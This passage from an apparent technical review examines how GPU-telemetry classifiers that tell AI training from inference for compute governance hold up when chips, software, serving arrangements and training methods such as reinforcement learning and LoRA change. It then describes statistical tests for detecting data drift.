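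The scores are evidence of this overlap. A new chip should make classification harder, yet in all nine cases accuracy on the held-out GPU model matched or exceeded accuracy when training and testing used the same model. Part of the reason may be that eight GPU models supply much more training data than one. Shared workloads would also raise the scores, and the published results do not separate the two effects.

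The same paper shows that unfamiliar workloads cause more trouble. When the researchers left out one ordinary workload at a time, the classifier averaged 97.6% accuracy on the missing workload. A real upgrade tends to bring new workloads along with new chips, since customers buy new chips partly to run models that the old ones couldn't hold. A stricter test would leave out a GPU model and a group of workloads together, then score the classifier only on those workloads running on that GPU. It would also use longer runs. The paper's 1,404 runs took about 65 hours in total, an average of less than three minutes each, so loading and start-up made up a much larger share of the data than they would in a training run that lasts for weeks.

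A universal classifier also needs counters that measure the same thing on every chip. Differences in how the A100 and H100 average power did not prevent transfer between them. But the researchers had both utilisation counters in their experiments, whereas a chip in multi-instance mode would lack at least 31 of the 166 features. They checked reported power against an external meter on only one GPU model, the RTX 5080. For ordinary workloads on that desktop computer, each extra watt the GPU reported corresponded to 0.97 W at the wall socket.

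### Other vendors and larger systems

All nine GPU models came from Nvidia, and no experiment used more than eight GPUs or more than one node. Rahman and Tajdari did not test AMD or Huawei GPUs, Google's TPUs, or Amazon's Inferentia and Trainium chips, and they propose repeating the work with equivalent signals on other hardware. Their results therefore support using one classifier across single-node Nvidia systems, but its accuracy on larger systems or other chips is untested.

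Some indirect evidence comes from AMD's MI300X, on which Jain and colleagues grouped workloads by how often their power reached different fractions of rated power. Training the language model Llama 2 fell into the same group as some inference runs with that model. Another group contained both language-model inference and physics simulations. The researchers designed these groups for managing power, not for detecting training, and their method ignores the order of the readings. The result suggests that the distribution of power readings alone would not be enough to classify workloads on AMD chips, but it doesn't show that classification fails on them.

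Moving a classifier from Nvidia to AMD would also require matching the counters. The two vendors' profiling tools calculate utilisation differently, so Jain and colleagues avoided direct comparisons. AMD's standard power function returned heavily averaged values, so the researchers instead calculated power from the change in the chip's energy counter between readings, then averaged successive pairs because the result was too noisy. Few researchers have checked the accuracy of AMD's built-in sensor, according to *PowerSensor3* (2025), which describes an external power meter for such checks. Without them, a provider cannot tell whether a difference in the features comes from the workload or the sensor.

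Rack-scale systems connect dozens of GPUs about as closely as older designs connect eight in one server. A training job that once sent data between servers over a network can keep that traffic on direct links inside the rack, where none of the nine counters measures it. For data-centre products that pair GPUs with Nvidia CPUs, from the Hopper generation onwards, Nvidia's tool offers separate power readings for the GPU and for the module that contains both. A provider that switches between these readings changes the classifier's input even if the workload stays the same. The largest model Rahman and Tajdari trained had 70 billion parameters and fitted on a single node, so their tests provide no direct evidence about training runs that need a whole rack.

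## When the software changes

Software determines how a chip carries out a task, and it also collects and processes the telemetry that a classifier takes as input. A software upgrade can therefore change the telemetry even when the customer, the model and the chip stay the same.

Providers usually know less about software changes than about new chips. A provider knows which driver it has installed, but customers often choose their own compiler, serving system and framework (the library in which they write a model, such as PyTorch). The software version is then a hidden context, as it was in the Cori study, and billing records don't include it.

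### Changes in the measuring software

A change in the measuring software can change the readings even when the workload stays the same. For example, driver version 530, released in May 2023, temporarily shortened the averaging window for power. According to *PowerSensor3*, it also introduced instantaneous power readings. Since then, anyone writing a power logger has had to choose between averaged and instantaneous readings.

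This choice can affect the data used to build a classifier. In *LLM-PowerTrace*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected power traces from 1,788 fine-tuning runs and 405 inference runs, with a reading every 100 milliseconds. For fine-tuning, they recorded instantaneous power with nvidia-smi. For inference, they used DCGM, another Nvidia monitoring tool, and mostly recorded a smoothed average that hides peaks shorter than a second. A classifier built on this data could distinguish training from inference partly by detecting the smoothing, which would no longer help once a provider logged both in the same way. The researchers plan to record instantaneous power for inference too.

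Counters for "utilisation" are just as easy to confuse. DCGM reports both GPU utilisation and a counter called SM activity. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) describes SM activity as the share of time that a multiprocessor (a group of cores) had work, averaged over all the multiprocessors on the chip. A program that constantly occupies a tenth of the multiprocessors therefore shows 10% SM activity but 100% GPU utilisation.

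A job's total energy use can help distinguish a change in measurement from a change in workload. If only the averaging of the power readings has changed, the readings become smoother or rougher, but total energy stays about the same. A new batch size or number format usually changes the total energy as well. The check isn't conclusive, because an update can also change the timing of the work without changing how much energy it takes.

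### Arithmetic intensity

Arithmetic intensity is the number of arithmetic operations a program performs for each byte it moves to or from the chip's memory. It helps explain why a software setting can make inference resemble training.

Suppose that one layer of a model multiplies a d × d matrix of weights (parameters) by a batch of B input vectors. Each vector needs about d² multiplications and d² additions, so the batch needs 2Bd² operations. A 16-bit weight takes up 2 bytes, so the chip reads 2d² bytes of weights and reuses them for every vector in the batch. Ignoring activations, which here are the input and output vectors, the result is:

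arithmetic intensity = 2Bd² ÷ 2d² = B operations per byte

With 8-bit weights, the chip reads d² bytes, and the intensity doubles to 2B. Ignoring activations is reasonable when B is much smaller than d. For example, with 16-bit weights and a d of 4,096, including 16-bit activations lowers the intensity at a batch size of 32 from 32 to 31.5, but at a batch size of 1,024 it lowers the intensity from 1,024 to 683.

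Whether a given intensity is high or low depends on the chip's balance point, which is its peak calculating speed divided by its peak memory bandwidth. Each second, an H100 can perform up to 989 trillion 16-bit operations and move up to 3.35 trillion bytes, so its balance point is about 295 operations per byte. A program below that intensity is memory-bound, meaning the cores spend time waiting for data, and a program above it is compute-bound. The layer becomes compute-bound at a batch of about 295 with 16-bit weights, or about 148 with 8-bit weights if the chip still calculates in 16 bits.

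The meaning of B depends on the stage of the work. A language model first processes the prompt, a stage called prefill, then generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, a stage called decode. In decode, each request contributes one vector per step, so B is the number of requests the server handles together. In prefill, every token in the prompt contributes a vector, so a single 1,000-token prompt gives a B of 1,000. Training also processes many tokens at once, so its forward pass is very similar to prefill.

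Larger batches and shorter number formats move decode towards the training range too, but by less than the formula suggests. The chip must also read each request's key-value (KV) cache, which holds intermediate results for the earlier tokens. Requests with different text can't share these results, so a larger batch gives the chip more data to read.

A compiler can change the intensity even if the batch and the number format stay the same. Suppose a program doubles every number in a list of n 16-bit numbers and then adds one to each. Running these as two separate steps takes 2n operations and moves 8n bytes, because each step reads and writes the whole list. If the compiler combines the steps, the program still does 2n operations but moves only 4n bytes, which doubles the intensity from 0.25 to 0.5 operations per byte.

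Cankur and colleagues estimated arithmetic intensity from telemetry by multiplying the share of time each part of the chip was active by that part's peak speed. If an 80 GB A100's matrix units are active 40% of the time and its memory 50%, the estimate is about 125 trillion operations and 1.02 trillion bytes per second, or 122 operations per byte. That is below the chip's balance point of about 153, so the job counts as memory-bound. By this method, 81% of 75,703 jobs on Perlmutter, a US supercomputer, were memory-bound in March 2025. But the method requires knowing the number format. If a customer switches to a format that the chip processes twice as fast, an estimate that still uses the old peak speed will be half the true value.

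### Inference settings in the training range

Rahman and Tajdari tested how often non-training workloads have the arithmetic intensity of training. They ran 286 configurations on an H100 NVL, and none updated a model's parameters.

| Type of workload | Configurations | Effect on arithmetic intensity |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification with ResNet models | 95 | Entered the training range as batches grew |
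| Prefill with GPT-2 models | 115 | Nearly matched training at 32-bit precision |
| Decode with GPT-2 models | 30 | Stayed memory-bound because of the KV cache |
| Changed number formats (ResNet-50 and GPT-2) | 18 | Shifted although the task was the same |
| ResNet-50 with only the forward pass of training | 9 | Closest to training in what it computes |
| Image classification with vision transformers | 19 | Entered the training range at a batch of one |

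Of the 286 configurations, 101 (35.3%) fell inside the training range, so a fixed rule that labelled everything in that range as training would wrongly flag all of them. But 35.3% is not an estimate of the false-positive rate in a data centre, because the researchers deliberately looked for difficult cases and counted each configuration once, however common it is in practice.

The training range also depends on software. The researchers derived it from dense models (which use all their parameters for every input) trained with 32-bit numbers. By the formula above, switching to 16-bit numbers would double the intensity of training as well, so the range would need redrawing.

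Rahman and Tajdari conclude that a classifier needs features that follow behaviour over time. The sweep is good evidence against a fixed rule based on intensity, but they report no classifier scores for these 286 configurations, so it doesn't test whether such features would work better.

### Counters and power give different groups

Workloads with similar arithmetic intensity can draw different amounts of power. In *Minos*, Jain and colleagues also grouped their workloads using performance counters, which measured how heavily each program used the chip's cores and memory. The resulting compute-intensive, memory-intensive and hybrid groups did not match the power groups described earlier.

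On the same dataset, the Gunrock library's version of PageRank, an algorithm that ranks web pages by their links, was compute-intensive, while the Pannotia suite's version was memory-intensive. Both were in the group with few power spikes (readings above the chip's rated power). If a customer switched from one version to the other, a classifier based on performance counters might classify the job differently, while one based on power spikes might not. The reverse can happen when a setting mainly affects power. For example, Llama 3 inference was in the low-spike group at a batch size of 8 but not at larger batch sizes.

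The mismatch may come partly from the chips, because the researchers measured power on AMD's MI300X but collected the performance counters on Nvidia's A100. The two groupings also overlapped, since nearly all the high-spike programs were compute-intensive or hybrid. The counters therefore contain some information about power, but a provider that replaced one set of measurements with the other would need to test its classifier again.

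Clock settings also make power features harder to interpret. When Jain and colleagues fixed the clock at 1,300 MHz instead of 2,100 MHz while training ResNet-50 on small images, the share of power readings above the chip's rating rose from 40% to 68%, although the spikes became smaller. A feature that counted readings above rated power would rise as if the job had become more demanding, even though an operator had only slowed the chip down.

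### Patterns over time

Features that track behaviour over time avoid some of these problems, because training repeats its forward and backward passes in a regular cycle. Wang and colleagues found this cycle in their fine-tuning traces, along with longer cycles caused by power dropping whenever the program paused to save a checkpoint (a copy of the model's current state). Software can change this pattern too. For example, a framework that saved checkpoints in the background would shrink or remove the drops.

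Inference can also draw power in a regular cycle. In some of their tests, the researchers kept a fixed number of requests running and replaced each one as soon as it finished. The requests started together and finished at similar times, so power rose and fell in a cycle about as long as the average request. A classifier that treated any strong cycle as a sign of training could mistake this for a training run.

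The number format of a model's weights changes the length of the cycle. Storing weights in 8 bits cut the energy per generated token by a median of 30%, and 4 bits cut it by 39%, because each decode step took less time. A shorter cycle can change autocorrelation features in the same way as a faster chip does, even though the model and the requests are the same.

Request timing affected the shape of the power trace more than any other factor the researchers tested. When requests were sparse or came in bursts, the chips sat idle between them, and the gap between high and low power widened from about 20 W to 1,100 W. Tests that send requests at a steady rate therefore poorly represent a service whose users arrive unpredictably. Changing how serving software queues and batches requests could have a similar effect, because queuing and batching also control when the chips have work.

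### Separating prefill from decode

Many serving systems interleave the prefill of new requests with the decode of ongoing ones on the same GPU, which *DualScale* (2026) describes as continuous batching. Newer systems often use disaggregated serving, which assigns the two stages to separate groups of GPUs so that long prompts don't delay text generation for other users. Serving can then produce several kinds of trace instead of one.

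*A Matter of Stages* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared both arrangements using three Nvidia L40S GPUs and models that accept images as well as text. These models have an extra stage, encoding, which converts each image into numbers that the language model can process. Each GPU handled all three stages in the combined arrangement and a single stage in the separated one. The table shows average power for the same Qwen3-VL model handling the same requests in both arrangements.

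| Arrangement | 4 requests per second | 20 requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| Combined, average per GPU | 263 W | 315 W |
| Separated, encoding GPU | 107 W | 185 W |
| Separated, prefill GPU | 143 W | 336 W |
| Separated, decode GPU | 262 W | 294 W |
| Combined, total | 789 W | 945 W |
| Separated, total | 512 W | 815 W |

At four requests per second, all three combined GPUs were busy almost all the time. After the separation, the encoding GPU was busy 6.7% of the time and the prefill GPU 21.3%, while the decode GPU was still busy nearly all the time. A classifier that processes one GPU at a time would therefore receive three very different traces from a service that used to produce three similar ones. Adding the GPUs' measurements together would not remove the shift, because total power fell by 35%.

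The prefill GPU is the most likely to cause false alarms. At 20 requests per second, it was busy 94.6% of the time and drew 96% of the L40S's 350 W limit. It was also running large matrix multiplications with little decode work in between. A classifier that relies on power, utilisation and arithmetic intensity could mistake this for training. Prefill has no backward pass, but that would distinguish it from training only if the classifier's features captured the difference.

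The size and direction of the change depend on the system. Sun and colleagues found that separation reduced GPU energy per request by 13.3% to 37.0% across four models, but they cite earlier work in which separated serving used more energy than combined serving. *Phase-Decoupled, Model-Calibrated Power Control for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) reports that, on a 70-billion-parameter model, one combination of a power cap and a fixed clock speed increased tokens per joule by 44% in combined serving but by only 4% after the stages were separated. Measurements from one arrangement are therefore a poor basis for predicting power in the other.

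Separated systems can also adjust the number of GPUs assigned to each stage as demand changes. If users start sending longer prompts, the operator may add prefill GPUs, and a larger share of the inference hardware will then produce traces that resemble training. None of these serving studies tested a workload classifier, so the effect on accuracy is unknown. Rahman and Tajdari's results don't settle it either, because they report that their collection doesn't include multi-user inference serving.

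## When training methods change

A new training method can make a workload classifier wrong by changing the measurements that training produces, as a new chip or a software update does. It can also blur what counts as "training", so that two careful people would label the same job differently. Better measurements can correct the first problem, but the second requires deciding what the rule is meant to cover.

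### What one training step does to power

In a typical layer of a neural network, the forward pass multiplies the layer's inputs by its weights once. The backward pass needs two multiplications of about the same size. One calculates how the layer's inputs affected the model's error, and the previous layer needs the result for its own backward pass. The other calculates the gradients, which show how each weight affected the error. In the fine-tuning traces that Wang and colleagues recorded, the forward pass appears as a short stretch of high power, and the backward pass is longer and more uneven.

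The step ends when the optimizer, the algorithm that changes the weights, applies the gradients. This takes very little arithmetic. AdamW, a common optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight. To update one weight, it reads four numbers (the weight, its gradient and the two averages) and writes back three. With 16-bit numbers, that is 14 bytes for roughly a dozen operations, or about one operation per byte. An H100 can do about 295 operations in the time it takes to move one byte, so the update is memory-bound, and power falls while the cores wait for data. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) concludes that this quiet interval distinguishes training from inference more than anything else does.

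Power dips only briefly during the weight update. For a model with 14 billion 16-bit weights, the update moves 196 GB, which takes at least 41 milliseconds at the H200's memory speed of 4.8 terabytes per second. Many training programs also run the forward and backward passes on several small batches before each update (gradient accumulation). In Gargiulo and Kulp's runs with gradient accumulation, a full step for a 14-billion-parameter model lasted 1.24 seconds, so the update could occupy as little as 3% of it. A classifier that reads power once a second will miss most of these dips, or receive an average in which they barely show, so it has to rely on slower patterns.

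Training on many chips produces a repeating power pattern, because the chips must combine their gradients before each update. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models this as a cycle with a high-power phase, for the forward and backward passes, and a low-power phase, while the chips communicate. Every step waits for the slowest chip, so the group stays synchronized. The length of the cycle is nearly constant within a run but differs between runs, depending on the model, the batch size, the hardware and how engineers divide the work. A classifier therefore needs to detect steady cycles of any length.

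### A test on unfamiliar models

Gargiulo and Kulp tested whether these patterns carry over to models the classifier was not trained on. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 and sampled the probe's signal 10 million times a second. They recorded 930 five-second traces of ordinary work, covering 25 non-AI workloads and 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. For each language model, they recorded ten traces of inference and ten of each of three kinds of training (full fine-tuning, low-rank fine-tuning and gradient accumulation).

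Their classifier is a two-stage random forest, like Rahman and Tajdari's. It uses 30 features that don't depend on the signal's absolute size, most of which describe how the signal's power is spread across frequencies. On models left out of the data used to build it, the forest sorted traces into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, compared with 55% for always guessing "training". Its macro-F1 score was 0.955. This is the mean of the F1 scores for the three classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. F1 is an average of precision and recall that is low if either is low.

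Very fast sampling contributed little to this result. Accuracy was still 94.6% at about 38,000 samples a second, though built-in telemetry samples far more slowly than that.

The comparison between training and inference was strict in that both ran the same model at the same batch size, so they differed only in the backward pass and the update. But the inference traces contained only forward passes similar to prefill, with no decoding. The researchers also chose settings that fitted at least one complete optimizer update into every training trace. A larger run with longer steps could produce five-second traces with no update. All the traces came from one chip, so the study doesn't test transfer between chips.

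New models are also an easier test than new training methods. A new model changes the size of the multiplications and the length of the step, while a new method can add, remove or reorder whole phases. The classifier's training data excluded the held-out models but included other models trained in all three of the same ways. A stricter test would leave one method, such as low-rank fine-tuning, out of the training data and then score the classifier only on traces of that method. Gargiulo and Kulp have published their traces, so other researchers could run this test.

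Rahman and Tajdari's 446 ordinary training runs also used familiar methods: supervised training (learning from examples with known answers), two ways of spreading training over several chips, and low-rank fine-tuning. Neither study lists any reinforcement learning.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) improves a language model by having it answer questions, scoring the answers and updating the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers use it to build reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. The model produces its answers in a phase called rollout, using the same decoding it uses to serve users.

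Several systems papers report how much of an RL step this phase takes. *History Rhymes* (2025) and *EfficientRollout* (2026) both measured this share to help speed up the phase. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) is a survey with some measurements of its own, and *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) documents the training of a Cantonese reasoning model in two sizes.

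| Source | Setting | Share of time spent generating |
|---|---|---|
| *History Rhymes* | Answers of up to 16,000 tokens | 91% (mathematics), 84% (code) |
| *History Rhymes* | Answers of up to 32,000 tokens or more | Over 95% |
| *EfficientRollout* | A 7-billion-parameter model, first 20 steps | 64% on average |
| *Rollout Efficiency* | Ordinary and long reasoning | 49% and 58% |
| *CantoneseLLM v2* | Long second stage, 8 and 30 billion parameters | 81% and 87% |
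| *CantoneseLLM v2* | Short first stage, 8 and 30 billion parameters | 37% and 23% |

The share rises with the length of the answers, and a few very long ones can delay everything else. In one *EfficientRollout* measurement, 99% of the answers were complete within 30 seconds, but the last took about 123 seconds. Chips that finish early are idle until the update begins. *History Rhymes* found that the first GPU to finish was idle for about 76% of the rollout.

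When the same chips alternate between generating and updating, most short windows contain no backward pass. The larger Cantonese model's median step lasted 889 seconds, including 770 seconds of generation. If the generation ran without interruption, about 83% of randomly placed 30-second windows would contain only generation. A provider that labelled the job by majority vote over its windows would call it inference.

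Flagging a job whenever any window looks like training would cause too many false alarms. An hour of genuine inference contains 120 windows, so with a false-positive rate of 3.1% per window, at least one would be misclassified 98% of the time if errors were independent. Errors within a job tend to repeat, so the true figure would be lower, but the rule would still flag many inference jobs. The slow alternation between generating and updating is a better clue, although in this example it takes about half an hour of data to see it repeat even once.

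That clue can disappear when developers assign generation and updating to separate groups of chips. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) report energy use for Olmo 3, a family of open language models whose training used this arrangement. They consider the generating group functionally identical to a large inference service. The power figures for each stage, all on H100s, show how little the training methods have in common.

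| Stage | Average power per GPU |
|---|---|
| Pretraining (the first and largest stage) | 620–649 W |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 560–660 W |
| Preference optimisation (learning from pairs of better and worse answers) | 272–361 W |
| RL, generating GPUs | about 600 W (estimated) |
| RL, updating GPUs | 130–220 W |

The updating GPUs drew so little because they spent about 75% of the time waiting for answers. A rule that associates high power with training would get these two groups the wrong way round. Utilisation is just as misleading. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) tracked GPU use while an AI agent carried out several model-building tasks. Pretraining kept the chips busy most consistently, whereas RL used them in frequent short bursts. These results come from a single run per task, and the agent's own working habits affected the pattern.

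Ordinary energy saving will change these figures again. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a separate clock speed for each phase. In one test on 32 H100s, the chips ran at 1,650 MHz while generating and 1,350 MHz while updating. A classifier trained to recognize the power difference between phases at default clock speeds would need new training examples.

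An RL run as a whole is training, since its purpose is to change the model's weights. It is less clear whether the chips doing generation should count as training, and the answer changes the measured size of the run. RL for the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model took 68,500 GPU-hours of generation and 27,400 of updating, so counting only the updating chips would capture less than a third of the 95,900 total. If a regulator decides that generation counts, the shift is partly concept shift, because a decoding trace that used to indicate inference may now indicate training.

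### Low-rank fine-tuning

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a model without changing its original weights. It adds two thin matrices for each large weight matrix and trains only those. Their product is a small correction to the large matrix. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights. At rank 64, Wang and colleagues' default, the two thin matrices together have about 524,000, or 3.1% as many.

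Freezing most of the weights shortens both of the phases that distinguish training. The optimizer has far fewer weights to update, so the quiet interval at the end of the step shrinks. The backward pass also takes less compute. It still carries the error back through every layer, but it skips the gradients for the frozen weights, which removes one of the two multiplications. The attention calculations, which relate the tokens of a text to one another, still need both. If attention makes up a tenth of the forward pass, and the small additions are ignored, the backward pass takes 1.1 times as much compute as the forward pass instead of twice as much. A whole step then takes as much compute as 2.1 forward passes instead of 3.

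Memory use falls as well, because the optimizer stores running averages only for the additions. A variant called QLoRA reduces it further by storing the frozen weights as 4-bit numbers. But Wang and colleagues found that QLoRA was slower and used more energy than both LoRA and full fine-tuning. A classifier that treats low memory use as a sign of a small job could therefore underestimate the size of a QLoRA job.

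Both telemetry studies included ordinary LoRA in the data used to build their classifiers, so their high scores suggest that a classifier can learn to recognise it. The scores don't show whether a classifier built before LoRA existed would have recognised it when it first appeared.

LoRA fine-tuning still counts as training, but a regulator may have little interest in it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training exceeds 10<sup>25</sup> operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) states that fine-tuning typically needs less than 1% of the computation used for pretraining and is too widespread for regulators to track. If such fine-tuning becomes more common, a classifier may correctly flag more training runs, but a smaller share of them will be the large runs that the rule targets.

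### Training across distant sites

In conventional training, all the chips exchange gradients at every step, which requires very fast links. With newer methods, sites train separate copies of the model for many steps before combining the results, so ordinary internet connections can be enough. According to Ansari's literature review, developers had used this approach to pretrain models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents, and one run, INTELLECT-1, synchronised its sites once every 38 minutes. Ansari finds it unclear whether such methods can keep up with the largest models.

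The signals based on communication weaken here. If sites synchronise every 38 minutes, only about one 30-second window in 76 includes the start of an exchange. The low-power communication phase becomes shorter or rarer, although chips within a site may still exchange gradients at every step. Sites also no longer have to wait for one another at each step, so their power cycles can drift out of sync. The signature that Heim and colleagues sketched in 2024 included tens of thousands of chips working closely together and little external traffic, and these two parts may no longer apply.

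Every chip still runs the forward pass, backward pass and update. A classifier that uses data from one GPU at a time should therefore lose less accuracy than one that uses network traffic, although neither Rahman and Tajdari nor Gargiulo and Kulp tested this.

When a training run is split across several sites, "training" is still the right label for each site, but a rule may apply to the run as a whole. A provider may not know how many other sites belong to the run, so it can't tell from its own telemetry whether the run's total compute exceeds a threshold. It would need a declaration from the customer or information from the other providers.

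### Models that update while serving

Some future services might keep learning from their users by making small updates between requests. Neither telemetry study includes such a service among its ordinary workloads, so we have to infer the likely effect from the parts of a step.

Suppose a service learns from one token for every 100 it processes for users. If processing a token takes one unit of computation and learning from one takes three, learning accounts for 3 of every 103 units, or about 2.9%. Average power and memory use would depend almost entirely on serving. If updates happened whenever enough feedback had arrived, the regular cycle would disappear too. Only an occasional backward pass and update would remain. To detect these, a classifier would need a sensor fast enough to record them and windows short enough that they aren't averaged away.

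Neither "training" nor "inference" describes this service adequately. If any change to the weights makes a job training, the whole service counts as training, including the 97% of its computation that only answers users. If the label depends on which activity uses more computation, the service counts as inference, however much the model changes over a year. A provider could instead report the amount of computation spent on learning, but applying a threshold for "a training run" also requires defining when the run starts and ends. Ansari cites a related concern that it becomes unclear what counts as a distinct model when developers keep refining one.

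### Will training stay distinguishable?

Rahman and Tajdari argue that training will keep using more energy per token than inference. The backward pass makes training on a given number of tokens use about three times as much energy as running inference on them. They call this a fundamental constraint, because the only way to remove the extra work is to stop updating the weights. They also cite measurements from Microsoft's data centres in which training drew more power than inference.

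The argument establishes a difference in energy per token, but telemetry doesn't count tokens, and power is energy per token multiplied by tokens per second. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion operations per token for a forward pass and 48 billion for training. A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second can therefore process 25,000 tokens a second in prefill, or train on about 8,300. Training takes three times as long per token, but the chip is equally busy either way, so it may well draw about the same power.

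Wang and colleagues' measurements support this. Power rose with the amount of work until the GPU approached its limit, after which more work made fine-tuning steps and user requests take longer. The energy of a fine-tuning step closely followed its computation, but to identify training from that, a provider would also need to know how many tokens the step had processed.

Even with a token count, the factor of three would be hard to use, because the energy inference uses per token varies so much. In the same study, raising the number of simultaneous requests from 1 to 256 cut the energy per generated token by a factor of 17 to 72. LoRA also reduces the factor of three to about two. In the Olmo 3 figures, the GPUs doing backward passes drew far less power than those doing inference.

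Gargiulo and Kulp's result is better evidence that training will stay recognisable. Their classifier distinguished training from inference on new models, even though its features ignored the overall power level and the inference runs resembled training as closely as forward passes can. This suggests that the backward pass and the weight update leave a distinct pattern, at least when a single chip trains continuously and the sensor is much faster than the built-in ones.

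Ansari takes the opposite view, that the distinction may not last. Classifiers work only while training and inference have different computational signatures, and Ansari expects that difference to shrink as the two converge in design. The paper presents no measurements of this convergence, so this is a forecast. Ansari also argues that the distinction may matter less even if it stays visible. Developers can make a finished model more capable by letting it compute for longer on each question, which adds no training. A perfect classifier would label that work as inference, and a rule about training would not cover it.

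The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because one concerns the training step and the other concerns whole jobs. None of the four methods above removes the backward pass or the update, so Rahman and Tajdari are probably right that a training step will remain physically different from inference. But jobs that use RL or continual updating also run large amounts of real inference. In the RL stage of the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model, a classifier that recognised every training step would still have labelled the 71% of GPU-hours spent on generation as inference. Whether that would be a mistake depends on how the rule defines a training run.

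## Detecting change without knowing the true labels

A provider that doesn't know which workloads are training can still check whether its data has changed. It can compare the classifier's inputs with older inputs, monitor the classifier's outputs, and look for workloads that resemble none of the known classes. These checks require little extra effort because they use telemetry the provider already collects, but they measure change in the data, not the classifier's accuracy.

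### Comparing old and new inputs

A two-sample test compares a sample of old data with a sample of new data. It produces a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both samples came from the same distribution. The operator picks a threshold in advance, such as 1%, and treats any p-value below it as an alarm.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares one feature at a time. For every value z, it calculates the share of old readings at or below z, F<sub>old</sub>(z), and the same share for new readings, F<sub>new</sub>(z). Its statistic is the largest gap between them:

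D = largest value of |F<sub>old</sub>(z) − F<sub>new</sub>(z)|

In the invented chip upgrade from earlier, with training and inference equally common, about 98% of workloads on the old chip draw less than 690 W, compared with 49% on the new chip, so D is about 0.49. With 1,000 workloads in each sample, the test raises an alarm at the 1% level once D exceeds about 0.073. A D of 0.49 would raise an alarm with only two dozen workloads in each sample.

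A KS test run on one feature at a time misses changes in how features vary together. Suppose memory use normally rises with power, but after a software update it falls when power rises. If each feature still has the same distribution, a KS test on either one won't detect the change.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the features at once. It gives every pair of workloads a similarity, which is 1 if their features are identical and close to 0 if they are very different. It then combines three averages:

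MMD² = average similarity within old data + average similarity within new data − 2 × average similarity between old and new

If those averages are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5, MMD² is 0.2. When nothing has changed, it should be close to zero. To get a p-value, software shuffles the workloads between the two samples many times and counts how often the shuffled data gives a result at least as large. MMD can detect the change in memory use that the KS test missed. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the sample size, and the test becomes less sensitive as features are added. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018), which compared shift tests on image data, used MMD only with samples of up to 1,000 new images.

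Another option is to train a second model, called a domain classifier, to tell old data from new. The provider trains it on half of the old data and half of the new, then tests it on the rest. If nothing has changed, it should be right about 50% of the time. With 1,000 test workloads, half of them old, an accuracy above 53.7% signals a change at the 1% significance level. This method misses small changes when data is scarce, and Rabanser and colleagues found that it did badly with 100 samples or fewer. Its advantage is that it ranks the workloads by how new they look. If most of the top-ranked workloads share a driver version, engineers can investigate that version first.

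All three tests normally assume that samples are independent, but telemetry windows are not. A job that runs for a week produces 20,160 windows of 30 seconds on each chip. If one customer starts such a job, a test that counts every window as a separate sample will report a highly significant change even though only one workload is new. Taking one window from each job avoids most of the problem. Some variation will remain because telemetry depends on job size, where in the machine a job runs and how busy the system is, as Cankur (2026) notes in *Longitudinal Data Analytics of HPC Systems and Applications*.

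The test can also miss gradual change if it compares new data only with recent data. In the earlier example of gradual change, the average power of inference rises by 5 W a month. Comparing each month's 1,000 workloads with the previous month's gives an expected gap of 0.02, so the test will rarely raise an alarm however long the change continues. Against a fixed sample from before the change, the expected gap passes 0.073 in the fourth month. By then the false-positive rate has risen from 2.3% to about 5.5%.

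### False alarms from many tests

Suppose a provider has 50 features and 20 configurations, each a combination of chip, driver and serving software. Testing every feature in every configuration once a week takes 1,000 tests. At the 1% level, each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, so the provider should expect an average of 10 false alarms a week. Many features are related, such as mean power and median power, so the false alarms will tend to cluster, with none in some weeks and dozens in others.

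The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which here lowers it from 0.01 to 0.00001. The chance of any false alarm in a week is then at most 1%, but the tests become less sensitive. With 1,000 workloads in each sample, D must exceed 0.110 instead of 0.073, and detecting the same gap as before takes about 2.3 times as many workloads.

Pooling the configurations would reduce the number of tests, but it would also make changes that affect only some of them harder to detect. Rabanser and colleagues' best method detected 84% of the changes from 1,000 samples when they altered every image in the new data, but 54% when they altered only a tenth of the images. A provider that replaces its chips rack by rack would have the same problem if it tested all its chips together, so testing each type of chip separately is probably worth the extra tests.

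A monitor can also produce false alarms while missing a real problem. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated a change that reduced a classifier's precision from 0.78 to below 0.70. KS tests on the three most important features did not detect the change. Another measure of distance between distributions, calculated for all 22 features, occasionally crossed its alarm threshold, even before the change began. These alarms were unrelated to how far the change had progressed.

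### Watching the outputs

The provider can run the same tests on the classifier's scores or on its final decisions. Rabanser and colleagues tried this on collections of handwritten digits and small photographs, which they altered by adding noise, rotating images or removing examples of one class. The table shows the share of changes that each method detected at the 5% significance level.

| What the test compared | 10 new samples | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
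|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs, KS | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Raw inputs, MMD | 14% | 28% | 55% | not run |
| Old and new data, domain classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| Classifier's scores, KS | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Classifier's decisions, chi-squared | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |

Testing the classifier's scores for change worked best, and every workload classifier already produces them. The test misses any change in the inputs that doesn't change the scores. The classifier's decisions also stay the same after such a change, but they may now be wrong.

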